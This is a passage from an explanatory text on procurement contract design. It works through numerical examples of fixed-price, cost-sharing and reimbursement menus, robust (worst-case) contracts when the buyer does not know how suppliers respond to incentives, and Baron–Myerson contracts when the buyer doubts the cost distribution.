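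A buyer who knew this disutility function could do much better. If it paid $750,000 plus half of the cost, a supplier would keep 50 cents of every dollar it saved, which is just enough to make it save the full half million. (Slightly more than 50 cents would remove any doubt.) Suppliers with innate costs up to 1.5 would accept, and the average saving would be 1/16, the most that any menu can achieve in this case. The simple menu secures only 50% of this optimum. If the burden were 20 cents per dollar with the same k, and the range of costs were wide enough, the simple menu would secure only 20%. A fixed price pays the supplier a full dollar for every dollar saved, which is wasteful if a much smaller reward would produce the same effort.

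### Sharing costs instead of fixing the price

The buyer can gain by weakening the incentive when the disutility is quadratic, too. If the supplier bears only a share s of its costs, its rent grows by s dollars, instead of a full dollar, for every dollar by which its innate cost is below the cutoff. Chu and Sappington (2007), in *Simple Cost-Sharing Contracts*, therefore replace the fixed price with a set fee plus partial reimbursement, and keep full reimbursement as the other of the menu's two contracts.

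In the example with uniform costs, a supplier that bears a share s of its cost cuts that cost by s/2, and with the best fee the buyer saves s(2 − s)²/32 on average, both in millions of dollars. A fixed price (s = 1) saves the buyer 1/32. The buyer saves the most at s = 2/3, where it pays about $778,000 plus a third of the cost. Suppliers with innate costs up to $1.33 million accept, and each cuts its cost by $333,000 instead of the efficient $500,000. The buyer's average saving is then 1/27, or about $37,000, which is 89% of the optimum.

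Uniform costs are a special case, so Chu and Sappington look at a family of power distributions,

F(β) = ((β − β₀)/Δ)^δ,

where β₀ is the lowest innate cost and Δ is the width of the range. At δ = 1 the distribution is uniform, and as δ rises, high costs become more likely. The other quantity that matters is Δ/k, the spread of innate costs relative to the most that effort can gain. Rogerson had treated this ratio as a measure of how much more the supplier knows than the buyer.

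Suppose innate costs still lie between 1 and 2 and k is still 0.25, but δ is 4. The average innate cost is now 1.8, and only 6% of suppliers are in the cheaper half of the range. The optimal menu saves about $92,000 per project. The best fixed price is 1.75, which every supplier accepts, and it saves $50,000, or 55% of the optimum. The best cost-sharing contract makes the supplier bear 60% of its costs. Every supplier accepts it too, and it saves $90,000, or 98% of the optimum.

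The gap widens if innate costs range from 1 to 3.5, so that Δ/k is 10. The best fixed price attracts only suppliers with innate costs below 2, who make up less than 3% of the total, and secures 18.75% of the optimal saving. A higher price would attract more of the typical, expensive suppliers, but the buyer would overpay the cheaper ones. The best cost-sharing contract, under which the supplier bears only a third of its costs, attracts 20% of suppliers and secures 80% of the optimal saving. Chu and Sappington attribute the difference to the fact that the optimal menu induces a little effort from many suppliers. A cost-sharing contract can do the same, but a fixed price can only induce the full efficient effort.

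These percentages are a poor guide to the money at stake. In the 18.75% case, even the optimal menu saves only about $6,800 on a job that costs $3 million on average, so a buyer who uses the fixed price gives up about $5,500. In the 55% case, the buyer gives up about $42,000 on a job that costs $1.8 million.

For any given δ, both menus secure their smallest share of the optimal saving when the range is wide, meaning that Δ is at least 2kδ:

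| δ | Suppliers in the cheaper half of the range | Fixed price or reimbursement | Cost sharing or reimbursement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 76% | 91% | 94% |
| 1 (uniform) | 50% | 75% | 89% |
| 2 | 25% | 50% | 84% |
| 4 | 6% | 19% | 80% |
| 10 | 0.1% | 0.6% | 77% |

With a fixed price, the share is (δ + 2)/2^(δ+1). The denominator doubles every time δ rises by one, while the numerator barely moves, so the share tends to zero as δ and the range grow together. With cost sharing, it is

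2 × ((δ + 1)/(δ + 2))^(δ+1).

With n = δ + 1, this equals 2 / (1 + 1/n)^n. The denominator rises with n towards e (about 2.718) but never reaches it, so the cost-sharing menu achieves more than 2/e, or over 73%, of the optimal saving for every power distribution and every width of the range.

The proof covers only power distributions and a quadratic disutility. Since real costs may well cluster around a middle value, Chu and Sappington also ran simulations with symmetric bell-shaped distributions. In the most sharply peaked case they tabulate, with Δ/k = 20, the fixed-price menu achieves 25% of the optimal saving and the cost-sharing menu 86%. They also cite a more general theorem by Preston McAfee, which shows that two well-chosen cost-sharing contracts achieve at least half of the optimal surplus.

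### When efficient effort differs between suppliers

All these calculations assume that the efficient effort is the same for every supplier. An and Zhang drop this assumption in *Simple menus of cost‐based contracts with monotone optimal effort* and find that the choice between a fixed price and reimbursement can do very badly if the optimal effort rises with innate cost and the menu motivates only some suppliers. This is probably because a fixed price appeals most to low-cost suppliers, who in this case have the least to save. Another common assumption in this literature is that the cost function is linear. *A structural analysis of simple contracts* tests this assumption using data on agents who chose between a fixed price and reimbursement, and rejects it.

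In *Contracting with Private Knowledge of Production Capacity*, Chu and Sappington assume that the supplier privately knows its capacity as well as its unit cost. In Rogerson's setting, the two contracts give the supplier no reason to exaggerate its capacity, and they still secure at least 75% of the optimal surplus.

### When one contract is enough

With δ = 4 and costs between 1 and 2, every supplier accepted the cost-sharing contract, so the buyer could have dropped reimbursement from the menu at no loss. In *Employing Simple Cost-Sharing Policies to Motivate the Efficient Implementation of Distributed Energy*, Brown and Sappington (2018) similarly find that regulators typically gain very little by letting an electricity utility choose among several cost-sharing policies.

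Gottlieb and Moreira give conditions under which a single contract is exactly optimal. They change two features of Laffont and Tirole's model. Effort makes low costs more likely but no longer fixes the final cost. The supplier also has limited liability, so the buyer reimburses the cost and may add a fee but can never charge the supplier for an overrun. Limited liability rules out the fixed price and every other contract on the optimal linear menu except plain reimbursement, because each of them would pay the supplier less than its cost if that cost were high enough.

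Suppose a job will cost either $1 million or $1.5 million, and the buyer offers two contracts. One pays a fee of $40,000 plus a bonus of $100,000 if the cost is low. The other pays no fee but a bonus of $200,000 if the cost is low. A supplier that achieves the low cost 30% of the time expects $70,000 from the first contract and $60,000 from the second, so it picks the first. A supplier that achieves it 60% of the time expects $100,000 from the first and $120,000 from the second, so it picks the second.

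Now the buyer withdraws the first contract. The less successful supplier stays because it can make no effort and lose nothing. If its effort stayed the same, it would cost the buyer $10,000 less. But it tries harder, because it now gains $200,000 from a low cost instead of $100,000. The buyer profits from the extra effort because each low-cost outcome saves $500,000 and requires a bonus of $200,000. Withdrawing the contract therefore reduces the supplier's rent and increases its effort. The buyer cannot do this in Laffont and Tirole's model, because high-cost suppliers would refuse the job if it withdrew reimbursement and left the rest of the optimal menu in place.

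With more than two possible costs, the argument needs a condition that Gottlieb and Moreira call multiplicative separability. Extra effort must move probability between the possible costs in the same proportions for every supplier, so that all suppliers agree on which of two contracts gives the stronger incentive. The condition always holds with two possible costs, but Gottlieb and Moreira admit that it is strong in general. If the result that best indicates effort differs between types of supplier, the buyer may want a different contract for each type. The single contract usually remains optimal if the condition holds only approximately, though in their supplement Gottlieb and Moreira construct exceptions that come arbitrarily close to satisfying it. They also show there that menus can be optimal if even the least effort imposes a burden on the supplier, which might then refuse the job.

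*The Power of Menus in Contract Design* (2023) shows how much a buyer can lose by relying on one contract when such conditions fail. It constructs examples with only three types of agent. In these, the best menu earns more than the best single contract by a factor that grows in proportion to the number of actions the agent can take. The examples are deliberately extreme and do not indicate what a typical buyer would lose.

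In the procurement version, Gottlieb and Moreira also derive the form of the single contract. They assume that lower costs are stronger evidence of effort and that the fee may never rise by more than the cost falls. The best contract then pays the supplier a set amount or its actual cost, whichever is higher.

This single contract is close to Rogerson's menu. If effort fixed the cost exactly, a supplier would know in advance which of the two amounts was higher, and both arrangements would lead to the same effort and payments. They differ when costs also depend on luck. Under Rogerson's menu, a supplier that chooses the fixed price bears any overrun. Under the single contract, the supplier keeps the gain if luck lowers its costs, but the buyer pays if luck raises them.

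### A good approximation needs good information

Rogerson's 75% and Chu and Sappington's 73% compare a buyer who designs an infinite menu with one who chooses the best pair of contracts, when both know F and ψ. Bergemann and colleagues therefore describe such results as comparisons under specific distributional assumptions. The percentages are not guaranteed for a buyer whose assumptions are wrong.

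Suppose the buyer believes that δ is 4, with innate costs between 1 and 2, and offers a fixed price of 1.75. If costs are actually uniform, every supplier accepts, and the buyer pays $250,000 more per project than under plain reimbursement. The cost-sharing contract designed for the same belief would lose $90,000. The opposite mistake is less costly. A buyer who believes that costs are uniform offers a fixed price of 1.00, and if δ is really 4, almost no supplier accepts. The average saving is then less than $1,000, whereas a price of 1.75 would have saved $50,000.

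A mistake about effort can be expensive too. If δ is 4, as the buyer believes, but k is 0.1 instead of 0.25, the fixed price of 1.75 costs the buyer about $36,000 more per project than reimbursement. With uniform costs this cannot happen, because the best fixed price equals the lowest innate cost, so no supplier that accepts it costs the buyer more than reimbursement would, whatever k is. Garrett later defended the same pair of contracts on different grounds, for a buyer who does not know the disutility of effort.

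## When the buyer does not know how the supplier responds to incentives

Suppose the buyer in the running example is right about innate costs, which are uniform between $1 million and $2 million, but wrong about effort. It believes that ψ(e) = e² and offers the optimal menu for that belief. In fact, each dollar saved imposes a burden of 50 cents on the supplier, and no supplier can save more than $500,000, so k, the largest possible net gain from effort, is $250,000.

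A supplier that bears more than half of its costs now saves the full $500,000, and one that bears less than half saves nothing. Suppliers with innate costs between $1.25 million and $1.5 million do best by choosing to bear a small share of their costs, making no effort and collecting a fee of up to $31,250 on top of their costs. The buyer saves $26,000 per project compared with plain reimbursement, instead of the $41,700 it expected. If it had offered suppliers a choice between a fixed price of $1 million and reimbursement, it would have saved $31,250 under either disutility function.

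Other mistakes cost more. In every row of this table k is $250,000, and the figures are average savings per project compared with reimbursement.

| The supplier's burden | Menu designed for ψ = e² | Fixed price or reimbursement | Best menu if the buyer knows the burden |
|---|---|---|---|
| e² | $41,700 | $31,250 | $41,700 |
| 50 cents per dollar, up to $500,000 saved | $26,000 | $31,250 | $62,500 |
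| 60 cents per dollar, up to $625,000 saved | $18,500 | $31,250 | $52,100 |
| 75 cents per dollar, up to $1 million saved | $17,300 | $31,250 | $41,700 |

The simple menu saves the same amount in every row because k is the same. It saves $10,400 less than the menu designed for e² if the buyer's belief in e² is correct, but $5,200 more in the second row. If these were the only two possibilities, the buyer would do better on average with the menu designed for e² if it thought e² had more than a one-in-three chance of being right. The case for the simple menu is strongest when the buyer has no basis for estimating that chance.

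### The best guarantee

Garrett (2014) studies a buyer facing Knightian uncertainty about how the supplier responds to incentives, meaning that the buyer doesn't know the probabilities of the possible responses. As summarised in Carroll's 2018 survey, *Robustness in Mechanism Design and Contracting*, the buyer trusts its distribution of innate costs, F, and knows that a supplier can achieve a net gain from effort of at least k. It doesn't know how much a supplier could save, how burdensome the savings would be, or whether paying the supplier half a dollar per dollar saved would have any effect.

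For each ψ consistent with k, the buyer averages a menu's payment over innate costs. The best menu is the one whose largest average payment across these ψ is smallest, a criterion known as minimax. Garrett proves that a menu offering a choice between one fixed price and cost reimbursement meets this criterion. Without the lower bound k, suppliers might be unable to save anything, so no menu could guarantee the buyer any saving.

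The simple menu guarantees $31,250 in the example. If the net gain is exactly $250,000, suppliers with innate costs up to $1.25 million take the fixed price of $1 million. If the net gain is larger, some suppliers with innate costs above $1.25 million also take the fixed price, and their higher costs mean that the buyer gains from each of them.

It is harder to show that no menu guarantees more. Garrett notes in his 2021 paper that the earlier proof needs adversarial disutility functions, chosen to leave the buyer badly off. In the example, linear functions are enough. Suppose each dollar saved burdens the supplier by c dollars and the supplier can save at most k/(1 − c), so that the net gain from full effort is k whatever c is. A buyer who knew this would calculate a virtual gain of k − c(β − 1) from full effort. It would ask for full effort from suppliers with innate costs below 1 + k/c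 and none from the others, and would save k²/(2c) on average. As c approaches 1, this saving falls towards k²/2, which is $31,250. A menu designed without knowing ψ can't beat the best menu designed for that ψ, so no menu can guarantee more than $31,250.

When c is close to 1, a supplier ignores any incentive that pays much less than a dollar for each dollar saved. Cost sharing then achieves nothing, and the buyer has to choose between a fixed price, which gives the full incentive, and reimbursement, which gives none.

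The argument extends to any distribution for which F/f rises with innate cost. As c approaches 1, an informed buyer's saving approaches the average of k − F/f, counting only suppliers for whom this is positive. The best fixed price saves the same amount when the net gain is k. For example, if the navy's yards can achieve a net gain of at least $10 million, the navy can offer them $80 million or reimbursement and its expected bill will be at most $87.5 million.

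Taken literally, the straight lines require absurd savings: at c = 0.9, a supplier would have to be able to save $2.5 million on a project that costs at most $2 million. But the conclusion hardly depends on this. Consider the curved function

ψ(e) = e − a(1 − exp(−e/a)),

where exp is the exponential function and a is 0.255. Suppose also that nobody can save more than $1 million, so that costs never become negative. The net gain from saving the full $1 million is again $250,000. At every level of effort, the net gain e − ψ(e) equals a times the marginal burden ψ′(e), so the virtual gain is

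(a − (β − 1)) ψ′(e).

If a supplier's innate cost is below 1.255, this expression rises with effort, so the buyer wants as much effort as possible. If the cost is higher, any effort creates more rent than it is worth. A buyer who knew this function exactly would save $31,900. That knowledge would be worth about $650 per project.

### Other menus with the same guarantee

Under a minimax criterion, only the worst case counts, so menus that perform differently in other cases can tie. Garrett finds that for some parameters a range of other schemes have the same guarantee as the simple menu. This happens in the running example if the buyer adds a third contract that pays $550,000 plus half of the cost. If ψ(e) = e², no supplier chooses it and the buyer still saves $31,250.

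If suppliers can save $250,000 with almost no burden, but no more, the third contract is a clear improvement. Suppliers with innate costs between $1.15 million and $1.35 million choose it, and half of them would otherwise have chosen reimbursement and made no effort. The average saving rises from $31,250 to $51,250.

The third contract does harm if suppliers can save $1 million with almost no burden. Under the menu of two contracts, every supplier would then accept the fixed price, and the buyer would pay $1 million each time. When the third contract is added, suppliers with innate costs above $1.9 million switch to it. They save no more than before but receive up to $50,000 more, which costs the buyer $2,500 per project on average. The buyer still saves nearly $500,000 per project, so this case does not lower the guarantee. No ψ with a net gain of at least $250,000 brings the average saving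 below $31,250, so the menu of three contracts has the same guarantee as the menu of two.

Neither of these two menus is better in every case. Garrett proves that no alternative with the same guarantee weakly dominates the simple menu, meaning that none has an expected payment that is never higher than the simple menu's and sometimes lower. Worst-case results often lack this property. Carroll cites an observation by Tilman Börgers that some contracts with the best possible guarantee are weakly dominated, so a buyer could improve on them in favourable cases at no risk. Garrett's result rules out this objection to the simple menu, but it doesn't show that a buyer should prefer the simple menu to alternatives with the same guarantee.

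### Why the answer is not a linear contract

The best-known result of this kind favours partial incentives. In Carroll's 2015 model, an owner hires a manager and pays according to output, and the payments cannot be negative. The owner knows some of the things the manager could do, how burdensome each is and how much it would produce, but suspects that there are others. Carroll proves that the best guarantee comes from a linear contract, which gives the manager a fixed share of output.

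For example, suppose the owner knows that the manager can produce exactly $100,000 of output at a personal cost of $25,000. If the contract pays the manager half of output, the manager nets $25,000 from this option. Any option the manager prefers must pay at least that much on average, and since the owner gets the other half of output, the owner also receives at least $25,000 on average. No other share guarantees the owner more. A bonus of $50,000 for reaching $80,000 of output would also net the manager $25,000 from the known option, but it would guarantee the owner less. The manager might have an effortless option that produces $80,000 slightly more than half of the time and nothing otherwise, which would leave the owner with about $15,000 on average.

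Linearity helps because it ties the owner's profit to the manager's pay, whatever the manager does. Carroll's owner also knows both the output and the burden of at least one option, so it can work out how large a share makes that option worthwhile. Garrett's buyer knows only the difference between savings and burden, which is not enough to work out the share. A net gain of $250,000 could come from saving $300,000 at a burden of $50,000, where a small share of the savings would be enough, or from saving $1 million at a burden of $750,000, where even half would not be enough. Only a fixed price is certain to secure the gain, and the buyer offers reimbursement for suppliers whose costs are too high for that price.

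### If the buyer knows something about effort

Most buyers know more than the buyer in Garrett's model. Engineers can estimate what a redesign would save, and buyers have some idea of how willing a manager is to work weekends. Whether such knowledge should change the contract depends on what kind it is.

Suppose the buyer knows that ψ is quadratic but not how steep it is, and is still sure only that the net gain is at least $250,000. The menu designed for e² then saves at least $41,700. If effort is less burdensome than e² implies, suppliers save more and the buyer's saving rises. The simple menu guarantees $10,400 less, so this buyer would be making a mistake by choosing it. The simple menu is worst-case optimal only because a buyer who doesn't know the shape of ψ can't rule out the straight lines and sharp curves for which partial incentives fail.

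Knowing ψ approximately can also be valuable, but only if the contract allows for error. Suppose the buyer believes that the burden is 50 cents per dollar saved, up to $500,000. The buyer's best contract then pays $750,000 plus half of the cost and saves $62,500 per project on average. If the burden is really 51 cents, no supplier makes any effort. Those with innate costs below $1.5 million still take the contract and keep the overpayment, so the buyer loses an average of $62,500 per project instead of saving that amount.

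A small change to the contract removes most of this danger. If the buyer pays $800,000 plus 45% of the cost, the supplier keeps 55 cents of each dollar it saves. The buyer then saves $56,250 if the burden is 50 cents and $54,000 if it is 51, compared with only about $30,000 in either case under the simple menu.

Carroll describes a related general result by Kristóf Madarász and Andrea Prat, who showed that a seller with a slightly wrong idea of its customers' preferences can protect itself by rebating a small part of its profit to them. If the error has size ε, both the fraction to rebate and the largest possible loss are of the order of √ε. Carroll and Delong Meng found a similar result for a much wider class of contracts. A buyer with a good estimate of ψ should therefore probably adjust the contract designed for that estimate instead of using the simple menu.

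Carroll replies to critics of worst-case models that real decision-makers rarely maximise a worst case, but they rarely have complete probabilities either. Both assumptions are simplifications, and a worst-case theorem can be read as a description of what a contract achieves with little information instead of as a rule for making decisions. This is a fair defence of the theorem, but it is less help to a buyer with partial knowledge, who has to decide which ψ to take seriously. If such a buyer can rule out some functions, the simple menu still guarantees at least the same saving, though another menu may now guarantee more.

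Laffont and Tirole's model and Garrett's 2021 version both give every supplier the same ψ, but the buyer may face suppliers whose ψ differs. The simple menu's guarantee still holds in that case, provided that every supplier can achieve a net gain of at least k. All the suppliers that the buyer expected to accept the fixed price still do, and any others that accept have innate costs above the price, so the buyer pays them less than it would by reimbursing them. But k is hard to find. If low-cost suppliers have little left to save, k must be small enough to hold for them too. For distributions where the best fixed price depends on k, overestimating k can make the simple menu cost more than plain reimbursement.

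### Predicting who benefits

Sometimes the policy has to be judged before the buyer learns ψ. Garrett (2021) considers an analyst who advises on whether to replace reimbursement with incentive contracts. The analyst knows F from past bills but has no evidence about effort. If the reform goes ahead, the government will study its suppliers or hire experts, learn ψ, and offer the optimal menu.

The two papers therefore differ in when nature, an imaginary opponent, picks the least favourable ψ. In the 2014 paper, nature picks after the buyer commits to a menu, whereas in the 2021 paper nature picks first and the buyer responds. If only k is known, the order does not affect the worst case. As the straight lines showed, even a buyer who knows ψ may save barely more than $31,250. The 2021 paper doesn't assume a value for k, so the analyst can't rule out that the reform will save nothing. Garrett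 instead asks how the buyer's saving must relate to the supplier's rent.

Garrett was interested in whether the buyer also gains when the supplier earns large profits, because such profits can discredit incentives. Britain privatised its public utilities in the 1980s and regulated them in a way meant to reward efficiency. The Blair government later imposed a windfall tax on them, in response to public anger at their profits and a belief that the public had gained little. Garrett finds that under optimal contracts, high profits are a sign that the buyer has gained as well.

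Let m(β) be the marginal burden ψ′ at the effort that the optimal menu asks of a supplier with innate cost β. The average rent R and the buyer's average saving G are then

R = ∫ F(β) m(β) dβ and G = W + ∫ F(β) h(β) m(β) dβ,

where h is the slope of F/f, W is the virtual gain at the highest innate cost, and both integrals run over all innate costs. The analyst knows F and h but neither m nor W. Under an optimal menu, however, W is never negative, m lies between 0 and 1, and m never rises with innate cost.

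Garrett first finds the smallest G that these facts allow for a given R by setting W to zero and considering every possible m. Every m that never rises is a weighted average of step functions, which equal 1 up to some cutoff and 0 above it. Each cutoff gives one combination of rent and saving, and these combinations form a curve. Averaging points on the curve gives every combination possible with W = 0, and the lower edge of this region is the bound. The edge slopes upwards, so a higher rent guarantees a higher saving. It is also convex, so each additional dollar of rent guarantees at least as much extra saving as the one before.

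The second half of the proof shows that the bound is tight by constructing disutility functions ψ that reach it or come arbitrarily close. When F/f flattens out as innate cost rises, these functions are again linear up to some limit on savings and rise steeply beyond it. The optimal menu for such a function consists of reimbursement and a single cost-sharing contract, the combination that Chu and Sappington studied. In the running example, a burden of 50 cents per dollar saved, up to $500,000, gives an average saving and an average rent of $62,500 each, which is exactly on the bound for uniform costs.

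From a given supplier rent, the analyst can infer a minimum for the buyer's gain but no maximum. If every supplier could save another $100,000 with almost no burden before the rest of ψ applied, the buyer's saving would rise by almost $100,000 and rents would barely change.

With uniform costs, h is 1, so the bound equals the rent. Under the power distributions from the comparison of simple menus, F/f rises by 1/δ for each dollar of innate cost, so the bound is R/δ. The buyer may save as little as a quarter of the supplier's rent if δ is 4, which makes high costs common, but saves at least two and a half times the rent if δ is 0.4. Because δ can be any positive number, no minimum share holds for every distribution.

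The buyer may save much more than the bound guarantees. With δ = 4, innate costs between $1 million and $2 million and ψ(e) = e², the average rent is $117,000, so the bound guarantees a saving of $29,000. The actual saving is $92,000. The remaining $62,500 is W, the virtual gain at the highest innate cost, which the bound sets to zero.

The split between the buyer's guaranteed saving and the supplier's rent depends on whether most suppliers have high or low costs, because a supplier's rent comes from the effort the buyer asks of suppliers with higher costs. If most suppliers are high-cost, the buyer wants effort from them even when it yields little surplus, and this gives every lower-cost supplier a rent. If most are low-cost, the buyer can get nearly efficient effort from them while asking almost none of the few high-cost ones, which keeps rents low. Garrett shows that the guaranteed saving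 is at least as large as the rent if F/f becomes steeper as cost rises and, for every cutoff, the average of the costs below it is no higher than the midpoint between the lowest cost and the cutoff. The saving is no larger than the rent if F/f flattens as cost rises and the average cost is at or above the midpoint of the range.

Evidence on costs suggests that the more favourable case is common. Garrett cites studies of water utilities, urban transport and electric utilities that find many firms with similar costs and a long tail of less efficient ones. Using a distribution that Gagnepain and Ivaldi estimated for urban transport, he calculates that the buyer's guaranteed saving is a little under twice the supplier's rent when rents are small, and a larger multiple when they are high. Gagnepain and Ivaldi's model is somewhat different, however, because firms also choose how much service to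 provide. Garrett also assumes that every supplier has the same ψ, and notes that allowing ψ to vary with innate cost can only reduce the guarantee.

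## When the buyer doubts the distribution of costs

In Garrett's model, the buyer trusts its cost distribution F but knows almost nothing about effort. A buyer who instead doubts F is easiest to study in Baron and Myerson's version of the problem, where the supplier privately knows its marginal cost θ and there is no effort choice.

We return to the city and its bus operator, with θ between $1 and $2 per kilometre and every value equally likely, but give the city a simpler valuation. The city would buy 4 − p million kilometres at a price of p dollars per kilometre. If it buys q million, the last kilometre is worth 4 − q dollars and the whole service is worth V(q) = 4q − q²/2 million dollars. A city that knew θ would buy 4 − θ million kilometres, or 3 million from the lowest-cost operator and 2 million from the highest-cost one.

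### Virtual cost

An honest operator earns the rent u(θ) = t(θ) − θq(θ). The argument that tied rents to effort ties them to quantity here. An operator that overstates its cost by a tiny δ gets the costlier operator's rent plus δ on every kilometre it runs, so the rents that keep operators honest satisfy

u′(θ) = −q(θ).

The operator with the highest cost earns no rent, so u(θ) is the integral of q(x) from x = θ to x = 2. With these rents, no operator gains from misreporting its cost, whether by a little or a lot, if the quantity never rises with cost.

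By the same count as for effort, the average rent is the average of (F/f)q, and the city's expected payoff is the average of

V(q(θ)) − (θ + F(θ)/f(θ)) q(θ).

The expression in brackets is the virtual cost, which is what another kilometre costs this operator plus the extra rent that buying it creates for all lower-cost operators. The city should buy until the value of the last kilometre equals its virtual cost. If virtual cost rises with θ, the quantity falls with θ, as incentive compatibility requires.

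For the uniform distribution, F/f is θ − 1 and the virtual cost is 2θ − 1. Setting this equal to 4 − q gives

q(θ) = 5 − 2θ.

| Operator's cost per km | Efficient quantity (million km) | Optimal quantity (million km) | Payment ($ million) | Rent ($ million) | City's payoff ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1.00 | 3 | 3 | 5.00 | 2.00 | 2.50 |
| $1.50 | 2.5 | 2 | 3.75 | 0.75 | 2.25 |
| $2.00 | 2 | 1 | 2.00 | 0 | 1.50 |

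Instead of asking for a report, the city can offer $2 million for the first million kilometres and a price for each further kilometre that falls steadily from $2 to $1 at 3 million kilometres. An operator adds kilometres until the price of the next one equals its cost, θ, which happens at 5 − 2θ million kilometres.

The city's expected payoff is 13/6, or about $2.17 million, and the operator's average rent is 5/6, or about $0.83 million. If the city could see θ, it would get 19/6, or about $3.17 million, so the operator's private knowledge costs the city exactly $1 million on average. If the buyer gives profit a weight α between 0 and 1, as Baron and Myerson's regulator does, a dollar of rent costs society 1 − α dollars, and the virtual cost becomes θ + (1 − α)F/f. The city in this example has α = 0.

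The contract is weakest in the last row of the table, where the city buys only half the efficient quantity from the highest-cost operator because a larger order would raise the rent of every cheaper one. If all operators turn out to have a cost of $2, there are no cheaper ones, and the city has given up service worth more than its cost without saving any rent. It gets $1.5 million, whereas an order for 2 million kilometres at $2 per kilometre would have given it $2 million.

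### Judging a contract by its least favourable distribution

If the city can't settle on one distribution, it could list all the distributions it considers possible, work out a contract's expected payoff under each, and judge the contract by the lowest. Economists call this rule maximin expected utility, and Itzhak Gilboa and David Schmeidler provided its theoretical basis in 1989. A city with only one distribution on its list is the Bayesian buyer of the previous pages, while one that lists every distribution over the range judges a contract only by its payoff at the cost where it does worst.

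A buyer may follow the rule because it dislikes unknown odds or because someone else insists on it. Mishra and colleagues consider an expert who trusts her own model but needs approval from a regulator or senior manager who doesn't trust it. They mention oil and gas procurement, where contracts must remain viable under conservative price assumptions.

Often the best contract under this rule is still a Baron–Myerson contract, computed for a different distribution. Suppose a contract M is the Bayesian optimum under some distribution F₀ on the list, and M's expected payoff is lowest under F₀. Any other contract's expected payoff under F₀ is no higher than M's, so its lowest expected payoff over the list can't exceed M's lowest. M therefore has the largest guarantee, and F₀ is the least favourable distribution.

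Finding F₀ is easy if one distribution is more pessimistic than all the others. As θ rises, the city's payoff V(q) − t changes at the rate

(4 − q(θ) − θ) × q′(θ).

The first factor, the value of one more kilometre minus its cost, is never negative if the city buys no more than the efficient quantity. The second is never positive. The city's payoff therefore never rises with the operator's cost, so the least favourable distribution is the one that makes high costs most likely, meaning its F is the lowest on the list at every θ.

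For example, suppose the city believes that F(θ) = (θ − 1)^δ, the family of power distributions that Chu and Sappington used, but knows only that δ is between 1 and 2. High costs are most likely at δ = 2. F/f is then (θ − 1)/2, half its value under the uniform distribution, and the best quantity is 4.5 − 1.5θ. The highest-cost operator runs 1.5 million kilometres instead of 1 million. The contract guarantees the city $2.06 million, compared with $2 million for the contract designed for uniform costs. If costs are uniform after all, the city gets $2.13 million, about $40,000 less than the contract designed for uniform costs would have given it. In this case, the city responds to doubt by ordering more from high-cost operators and leaving higher rents to low-cost ones.

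Sometimes no single distribution on the list is the most pessimistic, and the least favourable one is a mixture. Suppose the city thinks that either all operators have a cost of $1.50, or half have a cost of $1 and half a cost of $2. The best contract for the first case offers nothing that an operator with a cost of $2 would accept, and yields at most $1.63 million in the second case. The best contract for the second case yields $1.5 million in the first. If the city instead designs its contract as though the first case had a probability of about 27%, it gets $2.32 million in both. At that probability the resulting contract does equally well in both cases, so an opponent would gain nothing by choosing one over the other. The figure doesn't reflect how plausible the city finds the first case.

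### Between trust and ignorance

A city with reasonable data may think its distribution is probably right without being able to say how it might be wrong. Economists model this with ε-contamination, in which the buyer puts weight 1 − ε on its reference distribution and weight ε on an unknown distribution that could take any form. At ε = 0 the buyer trusts its reference distribution completely, and at ε = 1 it knows only the range of possible costs. Lopomo, Rigotti and Shannon (2021), in *Uncertainty in Mechanism Design*, use ε-contamination as their main example of a slightly misspecified belief.

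For the buses, let the reference distribution be uniform. As long as the city doesn't overbuy, the payoff never rises with cost, so the contaminating part is worst when it puts all its weight on θ = 2. The least favourable distribution therefore puts weight 1 − ε on the uniform distribution and the remaining probability ε on a cost of exactly $2.

The lump doesn't affect the virtual cost of any cheaper operator, because it scales F and f down together. It only makes the order from the costliest operator more important. Call that order m. Since quantities can't rise with cost, nobody may deliver less than m, and the best contract is

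q(θ) = 5 − 2θ or m, whichever is larger.

To find m, suppose the city raises it slightly. If the lump is real, each extra kilometre is worth 4 − m and costs 2, so the city gains 2 − m. If the uniform distribution holds, all operators with costs above (5 − m)/2 now deliver more than the city would like. For each of them, the virtual cost exceeds the value of the last kilometre by 2θ + m − 5, and this excess adds up to (m − 1)²/4 over all of them. The city should stop when

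(1 − ε)(m − 1)²/4 = ε(2 − m),

which has the solution m = 1 + 2√ε/(1 + √ε).

At ε = 0.2, m is about 1.62. Every operator with a cost above $1.69 delivers 1.62 million kilometres, and the cheaper ones deliver what they would under the Baron–Myerson contract.

| Weight on other distributions (ε) | Smallest order (million km) | Payoff if costs are uniform ($ million) | Payoff if every operator costs $2 ($ million) | Guarantee ($ million) |
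|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 2.167 | 1.500 | 2.167 |
| 0.01 | 1.18 | 2.166 | 1.665 | 2.161 |
| 0.05 | 1.37 | 2.163 | 1.799 | 2.144 |
| 0.2 | 1.62 | 2.147 | 1.927 | 2.103 |
| 0.5 | 1.83 | 2.119 | 1.985 | 2.052 |

With the floor at ε = 0.2, the city gives up about $20,000 if its distribution is right and gains about $427,000 if every operator turns out to be expensive. Raising the floor slightly above 1 costs almost nothing, because it affects only a few operators and takes each of them only slightly past the quantity that was best under the uniform distribution. So m rises with the square root of ε, and a doubt of 1% raises the smallest order by 18%.

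Adding the floor changes the contract much more than it improves the guarantee. At ε = 0.01, the original Baron–Myerson contract guarantees $2.160 million and the contract with the floor guarantees $2.161 million. A city that is 99% sure of its distribution therefore gives up about $1,000 of its guarantee by keeping the original contract. At ε = 0.2, the difference is about $70,000.

### When the buyer knows only the range

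Now suppose the city lists every distribution between $1 and $2. In one of these, all operators have a cost of $2. No contract can then give the city more than the efficient surplus at that cost, which is 4 × 2 − 2²/2 − 2 × 2 = 2, or $2 million, so no contract can guarantee more than that.

A very simple contract, a flat order for a fixed quantity at a fixed total price, reaches this limit. If the city orders 2 million kilometres for $4 million, every operator accepts and the city always gets a surplus of $2 million. Mishra and colleagues prove that, in general, the largest guarantee is the surplus from buying the efficient quantity at the highest possible cost, and that a flat order for that quantity attains it.

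Many other contracts also guarantee the city $2 million. For example, the city could pay V(q) − 2 for whatever quantity q the operator delivers. The operator then collects the full value of the service minus a fixed $2 million, so it chooses the efficient quantity, 4 − θ, and the city gets $2 million at every cost. The guarantee also holds for any schedule that buys 2 million kilometres from the costliest operator, leaves that operator no rent, and buys between 2 and 4 − θ million kilometres from the others, with the quantity never rising with cost. Such a schedule never buys more than the efficient quantity, so the city's payoff never rises with cost and is lowest at θ = 2, where it is $2 million.

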